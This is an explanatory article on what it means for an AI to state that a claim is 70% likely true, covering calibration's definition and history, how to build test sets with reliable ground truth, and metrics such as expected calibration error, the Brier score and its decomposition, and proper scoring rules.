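# Calibrated AI probabilities: what it should mean when an AI says a statement is 70% likely to be true

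## What "70% likely to be true" claims

An AI is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the statements turn out to be true. If a calibrated AI rates 100 statements on subjects such as history, drug doses and tax law as 70% likely to be true, about 70 of them will be true and about 30 will be false. The rating does not show which ones are false. If the AI could have identified them, it should have rated them lower.

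The idea of calibration is much older than AI. Meteorologists developed it for rain forecasts, and psychologists then used it to test how well people know the limits of their knowledge. Developers now apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models can give a percentage with any answer, but the only way to find out whether the percentages are accurate is to compare the models' answers with known answers.

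### The definition

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives the standard definition for algorithms that score people for risk. Carried over to statements, it reads:

P(true | stated probability = p) = p, for every p that the AI uses.

The upright bar means "among", so the left-hand side is the chance that a statement drawn at random from those the AI rated at exactly p is true. The p on the right is the probability the AI stated. "For every p" means the equation must hold at each probability the AI uses, so good calibration at 70% doesn't make up for poor calibration at 90%. An AI that only ever states 60%, 70% and 80% has to meet the definition only at those three values.

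Calibration depends, by definition, on the collection that the statements come from, which is easy to miss because the formula has no symbol for it. The same AI can be calibrated on sentences from an encyclopaedia and badly miscalibrated on sentences chosen because they fool people.

### One false statement, and forty

When a calibrated AI says statements are 70% likely to be true, about three in ten of them are false, so a single false one doesn't show that the AI is miscalibrated. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments, contrasts this with an extreme case in which a judge assigns a probability of .7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true. That judge is clearly miscalibrated, because about 7,000 should have been true.

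Most real evidence falls between the two. Suppose 40 of the 100 statements at 70% turn out false. A calibrated AI should produce about 30 false statements, with a typical spread (one standard deviation) of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6. It would produce 40 or more only about 2% of the time. Exactly 40 false is also about ten times as likely if 60% of such statements are really true as it is if 70% are. This result is strong evidence against the claim, but not proof. Four false out of ten is the same proportion but almost no evidence against it, since a calibrated AI would get four or more wrong about 35% of the time.

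These sums assume that the statements are independent. If 40 of them rest on one date that the AI has wrong, all 40 can be false together, and the 100 statements provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the theorems on when a judge whose probabilities obey the rules of probability should expect to be calibrated. A judge who learns every outcome before making the next assessment should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, a judge should expect to be calibrated over a set of similar events only if it regards them as independent. An AI that rates a batch of statements all at once gets no feedback, so a shared error can make the whole batch miscalibrated.

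### Whether a single statement has a probability

People often give probabilities for statements that are already either true or false, though one could object that the probability of such a statement must be 1 or 0. "Absinthe is a precious stone", for example, was false before anyone asked, so on this view 70% describes nothing. But Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, cites Barack Obama's remark, days after the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, that it had been "a 55/45 situation". Few listeners would have called the remark meaningless, even though bin Laden was either there or not.

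On a frequency view, the objection is correct but doesn't undermine the 70% claim. Probability applies to classes of statements, so "70%" beside a statement means that it belongs to a class in which 70% are true. The difficulty is that every statement belongs to many classes at once.

The betting view assigns a probability to a single statement. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) sets it out in a form that goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Let A be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Your probability for the statement is π if you would regard a bet that returns c(A − π) as fair, where the stake c may be positive or negative. If π is 0.7 and c is $10, you win $3 if the statement is true and lose $7 if it is false. A negative c reverses the bet, so you must be equally willing to take either side. The statement can be about something already settled,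 as long as neither party knows the answer. An AI has no money to lose, so in practice the bettor is whoever acts on its number. The weakness of this view is that someone's betting odds can be perfectly consistent with each other and still be a very poor guide to what is true.

A third reply is that 70% measures how strongly the available information supports the statement. Dawid notes in *On Individual Risk* that a personal probability depends on the event, the person and the information that person has. If one AI sees only the text of a claim and another can search the web, the first may say 70% and the second 95%, and both may be calibrated. This seems the most natural reading for an AI that checks facts, but it also has a difficulty. Hájek (2023) observes in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that the right reference class for a case depends on all the relevant evidence, and that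 working out which evidence is relevant already requires probabilities.

Someone can test an AI without settling the dispute. Dawid's 1982 paper points out that checking calibration requires only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, not the "true" probability of rain on a given day. But *The calibration question* (1984) states that a long-run frequency has no bearing on how good the probability of any particular event is, and it treats calibration as a feature of a judge's entire body of opinion.

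The average can be a poor guide to a single case. Suppose that of the 100 statements at 70%, 50 concern history and 45 of those are true, while 50 concern law and 25 of those are true. The AI is calibrated at 70% because 70 of the 100 are true, but a reader considering one of the legal statements would do much better to believe 50%. Hu adds that each case belongs to many groups, and that calibration within one group is no reason to think that group is the one that counts. No imperfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, either. For example, the 30 false statements form a group in which none are true, yet the AI gave each of them 70%.

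That last argument is sound but proves less than it may seem to, because nobody can identify the group of false statements in advance, as anyone can with legal statements. A fair reading of a calibrated 70% is therefore that, on average, 70% of the statements the AI gives that rating are true, and that a user who knows something the rating doesn't reflect has good reason to depart from it.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

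A weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day is calibrated, as Dawid remarks in the 1982 paper. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, had recommended that forecasters with no skill do this, so where it rains on three days in ten, they would always say 30%. Similarly, an AI that gives every statement in a collection the base rate, the share of them that are true, is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling true statements from false ones.

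Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that are right, and from discrimination, which is how well the numbers separate true statements from false ones. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 statements are true, and that any probability above 50% counts as a verdict of "true".

| What the AI states | Calibrated? | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all 1,000 | Yes | 70% | None |
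| 90% for 600 statements (540 true), 40% for the other 400 (160 true) | Yes | 78% | Partial |
| 99% for those 600, 1% for those 400 | No, badly overconfident | 78% | Partial |
| 80% for every true statement, 60% for every false one | No | 70% | Perfect |

The AI that says 80% and 60% looks poor on two of the three counts, but a user who noticed the pattern could tell from its numbers which statements are true. Its numbers could then be corrected. This correction is impossible for the AI that always says 70%, because it gives true and false statements the same number.

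Language models can behave like the base-rate forecaster in practice. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, with a reward for stating confidence that matched its results. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank, but that figure alone would not show that the model got no better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. Its stated confidence had only moved between a few high values that it used often. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%.

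Brier warned that forecasts can closely match how often events happen and still not be useful, since their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster uses each probability. Forecasts near 0 and 1 are generally the most useful, provided that they also match how often the events happen.

### Probability of "true" and confidence in the answer

People state these probabilities in two ways and often confuse them. An AI can give the probability that a statement is true, from 0 to 100%. Or it can first answer "true" or "false" and then give its confidence in that answer, which should be at least 50%, since otherwise it should have given the other answer. Lichtenstein and colleagues call these the full-range and half-range methods.

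The probability that a statement is true equals the confidence if the answer is "true", and 100% minus the confidence if the answer is "false". For example, a 30% probability that absinthe is a precious stone is the same as 70% confidence that it isn't. Confidence has a minimum of 50% only when there are two possible answers. For an open question, such as "What is absinthe?", it can be as low as zero.

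Converting an AI's probabilities that statements are true into confidence in its answers loses information. Suppose an AI gives 100 statements a 70% probability of being true and 60 are true, and gives another 100 a 30% probability and 20 are true. Both probabilities are ten points too high. In terms of confidence, the AI answered "true" 100 times and was right 60 times, and answered "false" 100 times and was right 80 times, all at 70% confidence. It was right 140 times out of 200, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. An AI whose probabilities of "true" are calibrated will also have calibrated confidence, but the reverse does not follow, so a tester who looks only at confidence can miss that an AI consistently overestimates how likely statements are to be true.

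In a 1951 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, eight weather forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 predictions and overstated the chance of rain through most of the range. The reviewers suggest that forecasters did this because the public more readily forgives a forecast of rain that never comes than a failure to forecast rain that does. In a 1962 set of 4,138 forecasts, the probabilities were instead too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom. This is overconfidence in the proper sense, and it appears whether one states the probability that something will happen or the probability that it won't.

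### Where the idea comes from

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every weather prediction include a number showing how confident the forecaster was. Lichtenstein and colleagues report his results from 1,951 predictions. Those he marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8%, and even the "doubtful" ones 78.7%.

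In 1950, Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, proposed scoring such forecasts by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, now called the Brier score. He also compared forecast and observed shares of rain in 85 forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. Forecasters improved with practice, and in the Bureau's nationwide data for 1967 and 1968, rain forecasts for the period immediately ahead differed from the observed shares by only three percentage points on average. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes of this kind that forecasters can give reliable probabilities. In 1982, Dawid stated the definition in the form people still quote, with rain on 30% of the days given a 30% forecast.

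Most other people did worse. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported that in a typical laboratory study, when people gave a probability of .70, about 60% of their answers were correct, and when they gave .90, only about 75% were. When people said they were absolutely certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, yet they were willing to risk money on those answers.

The choice of questions may account for part of the overconfidence found in calibration tests. Lichtenstein and colleagues caution that a few deceptive items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or to Bolivia, can make good calibration impossible. In one experiment they describe, judges who were overconfident in general were slightly underconfident on the easy cases, getting 87% correct with an average confidence of 83%. Overconfidence is the usual finding, though a test can exaggerate it. The Behavioural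 Insights Team's guide to better decisions, *Stay calibrated* (2025), describes it as rampant in fields from surgery to strategy. Wang and colleagues found similar overconfidence in three small open language models, which gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50% and were often highly confident in wrong ones.

### Why a user wants it

Users can take a calibrated probability at face value when deciding whether to act on a statement, check it or drop it. If only 75% of the statements an AI rates at 90% are true, a user who knows this can adjust, but has to remember the adjustment and hope that it stays the same. Calibration also lets users estimate errors in advance. Someone who relies on 200 statements rated at 70% should expect about 60 to be false.

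Calibration should also make probabilities comparable across topics. A 70% on a drug dose and a 70% on a medieval treaty should carry the same risk of error, so that someone with an hour for checking can spend it where a mistake would do the most harm. But an AI can be calibrated overall and still, as in the case above, be right on 90% of its 70% claims in history and only 50% of those in law. Comparing across topics therefore requires more than the other uses do, because the AI must be calibrated within each topic.

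## Collecting statements whose truth is known

An AI's calibration depends on the statements used to test it as well as on the AI itself. To learn what 70% means when an AI checks claims for a newspaper, a tester needs claims like the ones the newspaper checks and a source other than the AI to establish whether each claim is true.

### Sampling what the AI will judge in use

The most direct method is to draw statements at random from those that users have submitted, then determine whether each one is true. If nobody uses the AI yet, a tester can draw statements from the documents it will read. Ready-made collections take less work but are often lopsided. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a test of predictions about future events, came from a single database of armed conflicts.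 Good calibration on ForecastBench is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on sport or medicine.

Choosing questions for their difficulty can also mislead, by making an AI look more overconfident than it is. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 expert-written questions, rejecting any that leading language models could already answer. Every model they then tested had a calibration error above 70%. Some of that error surely reflects real overconfidence, but the filter would make even a perfectly calibrated AI look overconfident. Suppose such an AI is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. If the tester discards the 900 questions it got right, the AI is wrong on every question that remains and looks 90 points overconfident. The exam's filter is milder than this, since some of the models tested had played no part in the screening.

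The early experiments showed that people's calibration also shifts with difficulty. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) reports a later experiment in which participants underestimated their chances of success at an easy first level and overestimated them at the harder levels that followed.

The base rate, meaning the share of statements in the collection that are true, also affects calibration. Suppose an AI is calibrated on a collection in which half the statements are true. When it says 70%, the evidence it has found is 7/3 times as common among true statements as among false ones. Suppose it then reads evidence the same way in a collection in which only 20% are true. The odds of truth now start at 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 1, so they end at 1/4 × 7/3, or 7 to 12, and only about 37% of its "70%" statements are true. Testers can accidentally create a mismatch in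 base rates by balancing a test set so that half its statements are true.

### Ways to settle the truth

Computation is the best source of ground truth where it applies, because it takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it can't settle most of the statements that people want checked. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it for the mathematics questions in ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions for testing stated confidence.

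They checked the answers to the rest of their questions against primary sources. One question was about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, which can be looked up in the book. Documents can be used to check statements on far more subjects than computation can, and outsiders can consult them too. But a document can be wrong or out of date, and an AI that learned from it will repeat its mistakes and be marked correct.

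Expert panels can judge statements that no single document settles, such as a diagnosis. They are slow and expensive, and a single expert's answer is not enough. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several AI models attempted the question eight times as a cross-check, and internal experts made the decision. If an item looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the internal experts chose between them. Of the 2,500 items, they passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Models scored 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong. Using AI models as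 a cross-check is a slight worry, since ground truth should be independent of the AI under test, but the experts made the final decisions.

The last option is to ask about future events and wait for the outcome. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard for testing forecasts, because nobody can know the answers in advance. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, took 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They argue that the need to pay out bets forces precise wording, but Paleka and colleagues point out that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or disputed ways. Even questions about football need a rule for deciding the answer. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, counted a knockout match that was level after 90 minutes as a draw, even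 though one side then went through on penalties. Waiting for outcomes can take months, and this method tests only predictions.

### Statements without a clean answer

Some statements have no settled truth because their wording is loose. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) gives the example of asking what colour a flamingo's feathers are, which may be pink or white depending on the bird's age. Others rest on a false premise or a matter of taste, such as which of Columbus's ships was the most famous. Adding the missing date, place or definition usually fixes the problem. A partly true statement is best split, so that "The drug is approved for adults and children" becomes two statements, one of which may be true and the other false.

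Experts can also disagree about a clear statement. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that physicians may give different diagnoses for the same medical image. Two people should therefore label each statement independently, and a third should decide when they disagree. The tester should set this or any other labeling rule before seeing the AI's answers, because afterwards it is tempting to call a statement "ambiguous" when the AI got it wrong.

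Removing statements that nobody can settle makes the test cleaner but narrower. Zhai and colleagues kept their 689 uncertain items, 28% of the exam, as a separate, documented set. If users will submit statements like these, a result that leaves them out describes only part of the AI's work, so the tester should at least report how many were removed.

### What wrong labels do

Some labels will be wrong even after careful work. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* derives the effect for mistakes that fall at random. Let A be the share of statements that are really true and ε the share of labels that someone has flipped. With only two possible labels, the share that appears true is

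Ã = (1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A).

The first term is the share of statements that are true and correctly labeled, and the second is the share that are false and wrongly labeled. If A is 99% and ε is 5%, the terms are 94.05% and 0.05%, which add up to 94.1%.

| Share really true | Share that appears true with 5% of labels flipped |
|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 70% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 14% |
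| 1% | 5.9% |

Labelling errors move the measured share of true statements towards 50%, which makes a calibrated AI look overconfident. The effect is largest for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Of 1,000 statements that the AI rates at 99%, 10 are false, but 59 are labelled false, about 50 of which are really true. A tester who trusted the labels would conclude that the AI was wrong about six times as often as it is.

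An AI's most confident "mistakes" are therefore a good place to look for wrong labels, and Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between the models' confidence and errors in the exam. But correcting only those labels biases the results in the AI's favour, because it leaves in place the wrong labels that agree with the AI. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) suggests a low-effort check without this bias, which is to relabel a sample independently, drop the statements on which the two labels differ, and see whether the results change.

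Solving the formula for the real share gives (Ã − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns 94.1% back into 99% when ε is 5%. If the tester wrongly put ε at 3%, the result would be 96.9%, so near the top of the scale the correction is no more accurate than the estimate of ε.

Tuning a system on wrong labels can make it much less useful. *IntroConformal* (2026) describes a system that withholds claims about images when its confidence falls below a threshold, which is set to keep its error rate below 10%. With correct labels, its error rate was 5.4% and it abstained 25% of the time. After the researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, it abstained 77% of the time, because its claims looked far less reliable than they were. Mistakes that aren't random could instead make an AI look more reliable than it is, for example if the labellers and the AI both rely on the same faulty encyclopaedia.

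### Answers the AI has already seen

The text used to train a language model may include the statements later used to test it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a way to check. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age". If a model receives only "Jerica is" and completes the sentence exactly, it has very likely memorised the question. An AI that remembers the answers can be right 99% of the time at 99% confidence, but this doesn't show whether its ratings are calibrated for statements it hasn't seen.

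One way to test a model on statements it has not seen is to write new ones and keep them private. ConfidenceBench's first author wrote all 200 questions by hand, without help from a language model and without drawing on any existing set, and the team has not published them. Outsiders therefore cannot audit individual questions, and hand-written questions can still have faults. Fifty of the 200 were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, yet some models chose the right option much more often than the quarter of the time expected from guessing. The wrong options probably contained clues. Phan and colleagues published their questions but held back a private set. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably seen the public ones.

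The other way to prevent leaks is to ask about events that have not happened yet. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of leak. A model may have learned the outcome in training, or the material it receives with the question may contain later information. Neither can happen if the event is still unresolved. Ding and colleagues collected forecasts from four AI systems about 24 hours before each of the 104 World Cup matches.

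Many testers don't want to wait for events to happen, so they use past events and try to keep the AI from finding out what happened. Paleka and colleagues show how easily this fails. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 still prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became a major topic only with the pandemic. The selection of questions can also reveal answers. If a tester in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, and includes only questions that are already settled, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one collection had settled early in this way.

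The dates given for the end of models' training data are also unreliable, so testers leave a gap after them. Li and colleagues left six months, and counted a question as new to the models if it was settled on or after 30 June 2025. But they list later end dates for three of their four Claude models, one of them in January 2026, so some of the questions may not have been new to those models. The gap should start from the latest end date rather than the earliest. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date, which is safer still.

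### When people check only what the AI flags

An organisation that already uses an AI may have statements that people have already checked. Whether it can use them as the test collection depends on why people checked them. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model and hid some of the true outcomes. If the chance of seeing an outcome depended only on the information the model had used, the model still looked calibrated, but its discrimination could look much better or worse than it was. If the chance depended on the outcome itself, the calibration results were wrong too.

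The second case arises whenever people check statements in response to complaints, since readers complain more about false statements. Suppose false statements are twice as likely as true ones to be checked, as in one of the simulations. If a calibrated AI rates 1,000 statements at 70%, 700 are true and 300 are false. If people check all the false ones and half the true ones, 350 of the 650 checked statements are true, so statements rated at 70% appear to be true only about 54% of the time.

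Checking only what the AI flags is less harmful, because the AI's rating decides what gets checked. The results are sound for the flagged statements but give no information about the others. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) address this problem in medical records, where a program flags a few patients out of thousands. They check every flagged case and a random sample of the rest, and give each sampled case a weight equal to the number of cases it represents.

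For example, suppose an AI reads 10,000 statements and flags 400 as probably false, and people find that 300 of those are false. They also check 200 of the other 9,600, chosen at random, and find 4 false. Each of the 200 stands for 48 statements, so the AI missed an estimated 192 false statements, which brings the estimated total to 492, or about 5% of the collection. Without this weighting, the 304 false statements among the 600 checked would give an estimate of 51%. Because the estimate of missed statements is based on only 4 found in the sample, the real number missed could be anywhere from about 50 to about 480.

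### Refusals and "can't tell"

Some answers will contain no usable probability. Li and colleagues lost nearly a quarter of one Claude model's answers because they could not extract a number from them. Leaving such answers out makes an AI look better than it is if it declines the hard statements and answers the easy ones.

For this reason, ConfidenceBench scores a refusal as a random guess. Its questions have four options, so it treats a refusal as a randomly chosen answer with 25% confidence. For a true-or-false statement, the equivalent is a randomly chosen answer with 50% confidence.

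Counting each refusal on a four-option question as a random guess at 25% confidence works with the Brier score, because an AI that refuses everything gets a poor 0.1875. It does not work for calibration alone, because random guesses are right 25% of the time and the same AI would look perfectly calibrated. A tester should therefore report the share of refusals next to any calibration result. Recording the reason for each refusal also helps. Most of the refusals in ConfidenceBench came on questions about the wording of books, and most of those were over copyright, which has nothing to do with whether the AI knew the answer. If the AI says "can't tell", it is making a judgement about the question, and the tester can ask it to give a probability instead.

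### How many statements

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the uncertainty in an observed share. If a share p of n independent statements are true, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 statements at 70%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.21/100), or about 9 percentage points either way. An AI whose 70% statements are true 62% of the time could easily pass the test. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes 0.21 × (1.96/0.03)², or about 900 statements, because dividing the margin by three always multiplies the number of statements needed by nine.

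The tester needs those 900 statements for the 70% rating alone. If the AI gives that rating to one statement in twenty, a random sample has to contain about 18,000 statements to include 900 rated 70%. But getting the AI to rate a statement takes far less work than finding out whether the statement is true. The tester can therefore have the AI rate a very large pool first, then pick 900 at random from those it rated 70% and check only those. Corbin and colleagues found that selecting statements by the AI's own rating does not distort calibration results.

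The formula is unreliable for small samples and for shares near 0 or 100%. If all of 100 statements rated at 99% prove true, the formula gives a margin of zero, although an AI that was wrong 3% of the time would still get all 100 right about once in 20 tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using such formulas with fewer than a few hundred questions.

The formula also assumes independent statements, and statements from one article usually aren't, since a single misreading can affect them all. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The real uncertainty was about three times what the simple formula gave, so the 9,622 questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. Asking the same question three times doesn't triple the sample either. Taking one statement from each article is safest. A tester who takes more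 should treat the article as the unit when calculating the margin. However, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the standard adjustment for this is unreliable in small tests.

Statements about one event have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election, so a forecaster who assumed one winner had an even chance of looking very skilled. In the World Cup data, favourites that the betting market gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time. The market and all four AI systems looked underconfident, perhaps only because the tournament had few upsets. The four systems made 416 forecasts about 104 matches, but they backed the same result in 92% of matches, so the evidence is much closer to 104 observations than to 416, all from the same five weeks.

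## Measuring calibration

Suppose an AI has rated 1,000 statements, using only four probabilities, and a tester has found out which of them are true.

| Stated probability | Statements | True | Share true | Where a calibrated AI's share would fall 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 30 | 15% | 6–14% |
| 30% | 300 | 100 | 33% | 25–35% |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 65–75% |
| 90% | 200 | 160 | 80% | 86–94% |

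470 of the statements are true, so the base rate is 47%. Only the 30% group falls within the range that a calibrated AI would normally produce, so the AI is miscalibrated. The remaining questions are how badly, in which direction, and whether its numbers are still useful.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows the probability an AI gave to statements on the horizontal axis and the share of those statements that are true on the vertical axis. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. In the example, 15% of the statements given a probability of 10% are true, as are 33% of those given 30%, 60% of those given 70%, and 80% of those given 90%. The points for 10% and 30% are above the diagonal and the points for 70% and 90% are below it, so a line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which is the usual sign of overconfidence. An underconfident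 AI produces a steeper line. If an AI's probabilities are all too high, all its points are below the diagonal.

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) reports that weather forecasters were compiling tables of this kind by 1920. The diagram should show the number of statements at each point, usually in a bar chart underneath, because a point based on five statements otherwise looks the same as one based on 500.

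Many AIs use dozens of different probabilities, so testers group similar ones into "bins". *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) advises plotting each bin at its mean stated probability instead of the middle of its range. Suppose an AI gives nearly all the statements in the 80–100% bin a probability of 99%, and 99% of them are true. Plotting this well-calibrated bin at 90%, the middle of its range, would make the AI look underconfident by nine points.

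### The expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share true − stated probability|

Here n is the number of statements in a group, N is the total, and Σ means adding up over the groups. For the example,

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07.

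The AI's probabilities are therefore off by 7 percentage points on average. The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign of each gap, so the ECE doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low.

### The signed gap

The signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, shows whether an AI is overconfident (positive) or underconfident (negative). In the example, a probability of 10% counts as 90% confidence that the statement is false, so the AI has 90% confidence in 400 answers and 70% in the other 600, a mean of 78%. It is right 710 times (170 + 200 + 180 + 160), so its accuracy is 71%. The gap is +7 points, so the AI is overconfident.

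The same subtraction can use probabilities of "true". The mean stated probability is 50% and the base rate is 47%, a gap of only 3 points. This gap is smaller because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Among the 500 statements the AI rated at 10% or 30%, its probabilities imply that 110 are true, but 130 are. Among the 500 it rated at 70% or 90%, they imply that 390 are true, but 340 are. The first estimate is 20 too low and the second is 50 too high, so the total is 30 too high out of 1,000 statements.

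Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out. If an AI gives 500 answers at 60% confidence and gets 350 right, and gives 500 at 90% and gets 400 right, its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 75%. The signed gap is zero, although every confidence it stated was ten points off. ffrench-Constant and colleagues split the gap by type of question and found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst performer on ConfidenceBench, was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. A single figure for that model would understate its miscalibration.

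### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. In the 70% group, each of the 180 true statements adds 0.3² = 0.09 and each of the 120 false ones adds 0.7² = 0.49, for a total of 75. The other groups add 26, 67 and 34, so the Brier score is 202/1,000 = 0.202. A perfect score is 0, and an AI that answered 50% every time would get 0.25.

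In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms. With o for the share true in a group, p for its stated probability and b for the base rate, the form given by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, is

Brier score = b(1 − b) − Σ (n/N)(o − b)² + Σ (n/N)(o − p)²

0.202 = 0.249 − 0.053 + 0.006.

The first term, 0.249, is the **uncertainty**. It depends only on the collection of statements, and it is the score an AI would get by assigning the base rate to every statement. It is highest when half the statements are true and falls to zero when all or none are.

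The second term, 0.053, is the **resolution**. It measures how far the share of true statements in each group is from the base rate, so it is higher when an AI sorts statements into groups that are mostly true and groups that are mostly false. It is subtracted because a higher resolution is better.

The last term, 0.006, is the **calibration error**, often called "reliability" even though lower is better. It uses the same gaps as the ECE but squares them. If the tester replaced the AI's four probabilities with the observed shares of 15%, 33%, 60% and 80%, this term would be zero and the score would fall to 0.196.

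Gaps averaging seven points account for only 3% of this AI's Brier score. A low score alone is poor evidence of good calibration, because it can come from high resolution or from a collection with little uncertainty.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that lower Brier scores indicate better calibration, but their own results show why that is too simple. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied at 0.103, with ECEs of 0.069 and 0.086. Claude was right 76.0% of the time and Gemini 82.7%, so always stating those percentages as confidence would have earned them about 0.182 and 0.143. Claude's confidence ratings improved on that baseline by 0.079 and Gemini's by only 0.040. Gemini reached the same score largely by getting more answers right.

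A better ECE can also come with a worse Brier score. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) altered the internal signals of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to reduce its stated confidence. One setting gave an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161, and another gave an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. The alterations took effect only after the model had answered, so its accuracy, and therefore the uncertainty term, was the same in both settings. The setting with the better ECE almost certainly had lower resolution, meaning its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

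The three terms can show that a forecaster with a bad score is worth correcting. Dimitriadis and colleagues scored forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, where the uncertainty was 0.244. A leading European weather model scored 0.266, so always stating the base rate would have beaten it. The model's calibration error was 0.066, and its discrimination term, the counterpart of resolution, was 0.044. A simple forecast based on past weather scored better, at 0.234, but its discrimination was only 0.032. The European model was better at distinguishing wet days from dry ones, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

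### Why honest reporting gives the best score

A scoring rule is **proper** if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If an AI's real estimate is q but it states p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last part does not depend on p, and the square is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

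For example, if an AI's real estimate is 70%, its expected squared error is 0.21 if it states 70%, and 0.25 if it states either 50% or 90%. The plain average error, without the square, rewards exaggeration. The expected error is then 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the AI should always claim certainty. Lane's review repeats the advice not to report this measure at all. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because it counts 51% and 99% as the same verdict.

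The other common strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the AI gave to what turned out to be the case. It averages 0.596 in the example, compared with 0.691 for always stating 47%. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Probability stated for a statement that is false | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
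| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

A single false statement rated at 100% makes the average logarithmic score infinite, however good the other ratings are. This is defensible because nobody should give zero probability to something possible, but Lane points out that some labels are wrong, so the penalty may fall on an AI that was right. A tester can limit stated probabilities to between, say, 0.1% and 99.9%, though the choice of limit affects the result.

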